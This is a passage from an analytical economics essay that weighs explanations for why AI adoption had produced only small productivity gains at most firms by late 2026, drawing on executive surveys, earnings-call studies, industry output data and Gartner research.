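Layoffs cannot directly explain the missing gains at most firms. Only about 5% of executives in the four-country survey said AI had reduced their headcount. If AI would otherwise raise productivity by 2% everywhere, and layoffs wiped out the whole gain at those 5% of firms, the average gain would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. Ma's explanation can account for the rest only if workers also hold back at firms that have not cut anyone, perhaps because they have read about layoffs elsewhere. Polls and reviews suggest workers at these firms are worried too, but nobody has measured how this affects their output.

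Shallow use explains more than low morale does, and with fewer assumptions. People who use AI for less than two hours a week can't gain much from it, whatever their morale. Use is also lowest among some of the staff whose routine work AI might speed up. In a US Census Bureau survey that Keum and Wang cite, executives reported an adoption rate of 20.8% and administrative workers 9.9%. This explanation is compatible with Ma's, because fear may be one reason people use AI so little. Reich's survey suggests that fear is a minor reason, and many employees may not have found much use for AI in their jobs.

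According to the productivity J-curve theory, a new technology first lowers or hides measured productivity because firms must reorganise before they benefit, and the gains come later. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in US factories, using Census surveys for 2017 and 2021. Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher were at first 1.33% less productive, after accounting for their workers and equipment. The estimated drop was far larger for businesses on the margin between adopting AI and not. Early adopters that survived the dip grew faster on average over time.

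The factories also shed workers during the dip, and older plants abandoned useful management practices. Losing those practices accounts for about half of the older plants' productivity loss. Ma's explanation could also apply here, since a badly handled reorganisation can drive out good workers, but McElheran and colleagues had no data on individual workers. Their evidence also predates ChatGPT and concerns systems that are much harder to install than a chatbot. The J-curve is therefore a better fit for companies that are rebuilding their operations around AI than for the typical firm in the CFO paper, which spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and had little to reorganise.

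Data on listed companies suggest that the dip may be ending for some of them. At a Bank of Finland conference in June 2026, Rice and Guerrini (2026) presented *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, a study of earnings calls from 13,331 firms around the world. Unlike Ma's team, they ignored managers' tone and looked for statements that the company was using or investing in AI. They counted a firm as an adopter once it made such statements in two consecutive quarters, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms that had not adopted AI. The table shows how much faster or slower the adopters grew than the matched firms.

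| Adopters' yearly growth compared with similar firms | Before ChatGPT | From late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (not significant) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (marginal) |

Rice and Guerrini read the earlier figures as the first part of a J-curve and the later ones as AI starting to replace labour. The later gain in revenue per employee is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +3.3 points. A little under half of the gain comes from slower headcount growth, and the rest from a rise in revenue that could be due to chance. This is an example of the measurement problem, in which a firm can look more productive partly because it hired fewer people.

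The result still counts somewhat against Ma's explanation. If adopting AI while holding down staff numbers usually did serious harm, adopters' revenue should have fallen behind, and it did not. But most of these firms probably hired less without announcing AI layoffs, and the study doesn't separate out the firms that announced them.

Bottlenecks are the hardest explanation to reconcile with Ma's, because they can block the gains even when workers use AI willingly. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms with software engineers from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at adopters with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. After firms introduced AI agents, which carry out longer coding tasks with little supervision, engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted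 23% more changes for review.

Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed tasks and projects, and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more of the code back. If a team's reviewers can check 105 changes a week and AI raises the number written from 100 to 123, the team still finishes only 105, a gain of 5%. The gain is smaller if the extra code needs more correction.

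If engineers had resisted the tools by refusing to use them, they would not have produced so much more code. The estimates also rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment due to AI agents, so the firms did not make large cuts.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that AI's gains shrink between writing software and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, firms would raise their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, that the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks.

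AI is unusually good at writing code, but many jobs outside software have a similar review step, such as a lawyer checking a draft contract or a manager approving a budget. Layoffs could make these bottlenecks worse even if morale stays high and the remaining employees are happy to use AI, because a company that dismisses the experienced people who check AI's work will finish less of it.

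## Whether the gains had arrived by October 2026

By October 2026 the survey answers behind the 90% figure were nine to eleven months old, and companies had bought a lot of AI since then. Newer surveys suggest that the gains had grown but were still small at most firms. Output per worker was rising fast in a few US industries, though economists disagreed about how much AI contributed.

### The revised survey

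On 26 October Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter about AI and American workers, summarised a new revision of the four-country survey. Executives now estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The March version by Yotzov and colleagues gave totals for three years, so a reader who puts its 0.29% beside the new 0.2 will think that the gain shrank. In fact it roughly doubled:

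past: 1.002³ − 1 ≈ 0.6%

expected: 1.006³ − 1 ≈ 1.8%

| | March version | October revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% |
| Past productivity gain, per year | about 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Past productivity gain, three-year total | 0.29% | about 0.6% |
| Expected productivity gain, per year | about 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Expected productivity gain, three-year total | 1.44% | about 1.8% |

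Rounding can't explain the increase in the past gain. A figure of 0.2 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the three-year total is between 0.45% and 0.75%, and even the low end is well above 0.29%.

Orrell describes the 78% as the share of all surveyed firms. The same share of American firms used AI in the first round, so an American figure may have slipped into the summary. But Orrell separately labels another figure, AI spending of about $2,000 per employee this year, as American, which makes a mix-up less likely. The spending figure is probably not new, since it matches the $2,068 that US firms gave in March.

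The sample has probably changed too. In May the Atlanta Fed (2026) announced that more central banks would help with the update and survey firms in more parts of the world. If firms in the new countries use AI more or gain more from it, the averages would rise even if answers from the original four countries stayed the same.

Suppose the new countries make up half of the revised sample, and firms in the original four countries answered exactly as before. Then 87% of the new firms would have to use AI, their past gain would have to average about 0.9%, and their expected gain about 2.2%. The expected gain is easy to believe, because American executives had already forecast 2.25%. The other two figures are harder to believe, because none of the original countries had more than 78% of firms using AI or reported a past gain above 0.49%. If the new countries make up only a third of the sample,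 their past gain would have to average about 1.2%.

Giving American firms more weight would not explain the higher past gain either, because they reported a gain of only 0.24% in the first round, which was below the average. So a change in the sample could explain most of the increase in the forecast, but newer answers probably explain much of the increase in the past gain. If they explain all of it, AI raised these firms' productivity about as much in under a year as in the three years before, which would be a sharp acceleration from almost nothing.

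Executives still reported that AI had close to zero net effect on employment over the past three years, while more than 40% of firms expected it to raise or lower their employment. An average near zero can result from many dismissals at some firms and as much hiring at others.

### Whether nine in ten still saw no effect

The gains had probably not arrived by October 2026, at least in productivity. Orrell does not give the share of firms that reported no effect, but the new overall average of 0.6% allows a rough estimate. In the first round, firms that noticed an effect had an average gain of about 2.6%. If that is still true, about 23% of firms noticed an effect (0.6 ÷ 2.6) and 77% did not. Because the published figure is rounded, the share that did not could be anywhere from 71% to 83%.

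If 89% of firms still had no productivity gain, the other 11% would need an average gain of about 5.5%. Counting small gains as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, around three in five of those firms would have to report a gain of more than 5%. That is possible if AI transformed a few companies in 2026 and did nothing for the rest. More likely, modest gains spread to more firms, so about three-quarters is a better guess than nine in ten for the share with no gain by the autumn. The old figure for employment may well have still been accurate.

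A New Zealand government survey had much more positive results. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) says that 52% of the nearly 10,000 businesses surveyed were using AI. Almost 60% of those users said it had increased worker productivity. They make up about 31% of all the businesses surveyed, compared with 11% in the first round of the four-country survey. Among the businesses using AI, 68% also reported operational benefits such as getting accurate information faster.

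Australia is a fairer comparison because its economy is more like New Zealand's. In the first round, 21% of Australian firms reported an effect on productivity and 59% used AI, so at most about 36% of users had noticed one. Some of the remaining gap may be due to better tools, since the New Zealand survey is newer. The questions also differ, as the New Zealand survey covered worker productivity and the Australian one covered sales per employee. Executives in the CFO survey also reported bigger gains in output per worker than their revenue figures implied.

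Nearly 90% of the New Zealand businesses using AI reported no change in overall employment. Out of every 100, almost 60 had more productive workers and only a little over 10 had changed their staff numbers, so close to 50, at the least, got the gain without changing the size of their workforce. Most of the businesses that gained did not need to dismiss anyone to do so.

### Apollo's "zero financial payoff"

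Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist, looked at company accounts instead of asking executives. He compared the Magnificent Seven, the seven largest US technology companies, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven and stayed flat at the rest. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech".

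Apollo is an asset manager and can gain or lose money when investors change their minds about technology shares. That is a reason to be careful with Slok's stronger wording, but less of a reason to doubt his charts, which other economists can check against the same published accounts.

The charts are weaker evidence than they look, both for and against gains from AI at work. The seven companies include some that sell AI or the chips and computing it needs. If a chipmaker with 10,000 employees doubles its sales from $10 billion to $20 billion because everyone else is buying AI, its revenue per worker doubles to $2 million, even if none of its staff has ever used a chatbot. Rising revenue at such a company shows that customers are spending on AI, which is a cost to them until they get something back.

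Productivity could have risen at the other 493 companies even if their revenue was flat. If AI lets each employee of an accounting firm complete 10% more audits, and competition forces the firm to cut its price by 9%, revenue per worker hardly changes (1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1.00). The clients get the benefit. The firm's shareholders get no payoff, which was Slok's point, but AI has still made the employees more productive.

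Flat margins are also hard to reconcile with Slok's own suggestion that companies were keeping AI's gains by holding down pay. Slower wage growth should raise margins unless something else uses up the savings. Companies may have spent the savings on AI, or those keeping the gains may have been mostly in technology.

Slok adds a test based on national data rather than prices at single companies. According to Orrell, he found that utilisation-adjusted productivity growth had not accelerated since AI arrived. This measure removes changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The adjustment matters because a factory that runs a second shift when orders pick up produces more from the same equipment without getting better at anything. The adjustment is an estimate, though, and could easily miss an effect of a few tenths of a point.

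Slok also thinks that many firms treat AI as an expense rather than a new source of revenue, and that, in the words of Moore's headline, "mainstream corporate America is pulling back". In March, however, US firms had told the Atlanta Fed that they would spend about 50% more on AI per employee in 2026 than in 2025. Both accounts could be right if companies changed their plans during the year, or if a few heavy spenders kept the average up while many others cut back. Spending figures for the whole of 2026 should settle whether companies pulled back.

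### Three industries that pulled ahead

Eric Basmajian, founder of the research firm EPB Research, reached a more hopeful conclusion from official US data. He divided the combined output of the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) by the number of people on their payrolls. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports his results.

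| Growth in output per worker, per year | 2005 to 2022 | Since the end of 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, professional services and finance | 2.2% | about 5% | +2.8 points |
| Rest of the US private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% | +0.5 points |

The three industries employ about 15% of workers but produce roughly a quarter of private output. Weighted by output, their acceleration adds about 0.7 points a year to growth (a quarter of 2.8), and the acceleration in the other industries adds almost 0.4 (three-quarters of 0.5). So about a third of the acceleration came from industries that use little AI. Something other than AI probably caused that third, and it may also have raised growth in the three industries that use AI heavily.

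The information sector, which covers software publishing, telecoms and data processing, grew fastest. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, its output rose by 35% after inflation while its payrolls shrank by 10%, so output per job rose by 50% (1.35 ÷ 0.90). With the same output and no job losses, output per job would have risen by 35%, so the job losses account for some, but not most, of the increase.

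The sector had also been growing quickly long before chatbots. Human Resources Director calculates that output per job is now about 19% above its earlier trend. If so, the trend alone would have produced an increase of about 26%, roughly half of the 50% rise. A gain of 19% above trend is still large for three and a half years. Productivity growth in the sector has not faded, either, with economists at the St. Louis Fed putting it at 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

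Some of this growth came from selling AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that firms producing AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company with a few thousand employees that earns billions from a model raises output per worker in the information sector, even if its customers get no use out of it.

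Basmajian and Slok seem to disagree about finance and professional services. Basmajian finds fast growth there, while Slok finds none across his 493 companies, which include firms in those industries. But they measured different things. Government statisticians try to remove price changes from output, so if the accounting firm does 10% more audits for the same revenue, they would record 10% more output, while the firm's accounts would show no growth. Basmajian's data also include the many small and private firms that are not in the S&P 500. And Slok averaged his companies across all industries, so gains at banks could be hidden by results at retailers, utilities and oil companies.

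### Jobs in the industries that use AI most

Goldman Sachs published two notes on AI and employment in the same fortnight. In a note dated 26 October, its economists found that non-manufacturing US industries that rely more on AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Both links were statistically significant, *Human Resources Director* reported, but they could have arisen without AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and would probably have cut back afterwards even without ChatGPT.

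Four days earlier, Joseph Briggs, one of the bank's economists, had estimated the effect at about 10,000 jobs, the amount by which employment in the industries most exposed to AI was below its long-run trend over three months. That is fewer than one in ten thousand private-sector jobs, and hiring to build AI infrastructure roughly offset the shortfall. By comparison, employers blamed AI for about 18,400 announced cuts between July and September.

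The same part of the economy stood out in the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Tabarrok noted that information was the only sector in which fewer than 92% of firms said AI had not changed their employment.

Briggs also warned that companies have tended to automate in downturns, writing that "historically automation-related labor disruption is quite cyclical." A manager who puts off reorganising a department while business is good may do it quickly once sales fall. If companies follow this pattern in the next recession, layoffs and output per worker could both jump, and it would be even harder to separate the cuts AI had made possible from those the recession had forced.

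### Ma's alternative explanation

Ma wrote in the August essay that remote work or factors such as downsizing in the technology sector explain US productivity growth since 2021 better than AI does. His point about AI is well supported. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so generative AI cannot have caused growth before then. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than the spread of generative AI. They published on 12 November but finished most of the analysis in June, so they could have missed a change over the summer.

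The executives' own estimates lead to a similar answer. US productivity grew by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed. If AI added 0.2 percentage points a year, as firms in the revised survey estimate, it accounted for about a tenth of growth at that pace. Even if AI's true effect was twice as large, most of the growth must have come from other sources.

Productivity growth of 2.2% is good by recent standards but not unprecedented. According to a Fortune article about the four-country survey, US productivity grew by 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973, then slowed to 1.1% despite the spread of computers. If growth fell back to 1.1%, the 0.6 points a year that executives expect from AI would raise it to 1.7%, a third of the way back to 2.9%.

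Ma's two alternatives are not equally convincing. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times compared countries and found little sign of the American rise in productivity in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. That counts against AI as the main cause, because British and German firms use it almost as widely as American ones and reported about the same gains in the first round of the survey. It counts against remote work too, because millions of British and Canadian office workers also began working from home in 2020, and many still do for part of the week.

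Downsizing fits the timing better than AI does. Burn-Murdoch argues that the rise in American productivity comes largely from the technology sector, where payrolls have been flat or shrinking, and that it began in 2022, when interest rates rose and money for expansion became expensive. But companies can't keep correcting the same hiring mistake for years. If productivity in the information sector is still growing at close to 13.7% a year in 2027, downsizing will look like a much weaker explanation and AI a more plausible one.

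Ma's earlier research found that return-to-office mandates don't help companies. That does little to support the remote-work explanation, which requires working from home to have raised the productivity of a whole country.

### Companies that missed their targets

Just 3% of organisations say they have hit their productivity and savings goals from using AI, according to Gartner research reported by Moore on 28 October (*Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, 2026). This is even bleaker than the 90% figure, but it measures success against what companies hoped for. A company that planned to save 20% and saved 8% would have missed its goal, although 8% is far more than the average gain in any of the executive surveys. The 3% figure therefore depends as much on how ambitious the goals were as on the technology.

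Few companies achieved their goals, which is still awkward for those that have already cut jobs. In Gartner's survey of large companies, 80% of those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. The survey may not cover the same companies as the research on goals. But cutting jobs should make it easy to meet a savings target, unless the cuts were small or the AI cost as much as the staff did.

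*AI's anti-change agents*, an Axios article by Peck (2026), describes a private dinner of personnel executives in the autumn at which one guest reported inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value the spending had created. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that individuals at almost every company had reported gains that did not appear in the company's results, or even in a department's. He said faster coding had not sped up decisions about what to do with the code.

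Companies are also holding back because of security and legal liability, which neither the executive surveys nor Ma's essay covered. Banks worry about hackers, and about having to pay if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consultancy AlixPartners, said that firms which think they might be liable are stopping. He sells help with reorganising companies, so he has an interest in making the job sound hard, but banks have good reasons for this caution. A bank with enthusiastic staff and excellent software could still report no gain if its lawyers will not let it use the software where it would help most.

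Boards are losing patience. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders because they could not make the change to AI. Managers who announced AI layoffs may therefore lose their own jobs if they fail to deliver the gains. If Ma is right about fear, this could make matters worse, because frightened managers who need quick results have a strong reason to cut more jobs.

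In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. This resistance includes the fear that Ma describes, but it can also come from a department head who likes the old system or a finance team that wants to see last year's results before paying for another year.
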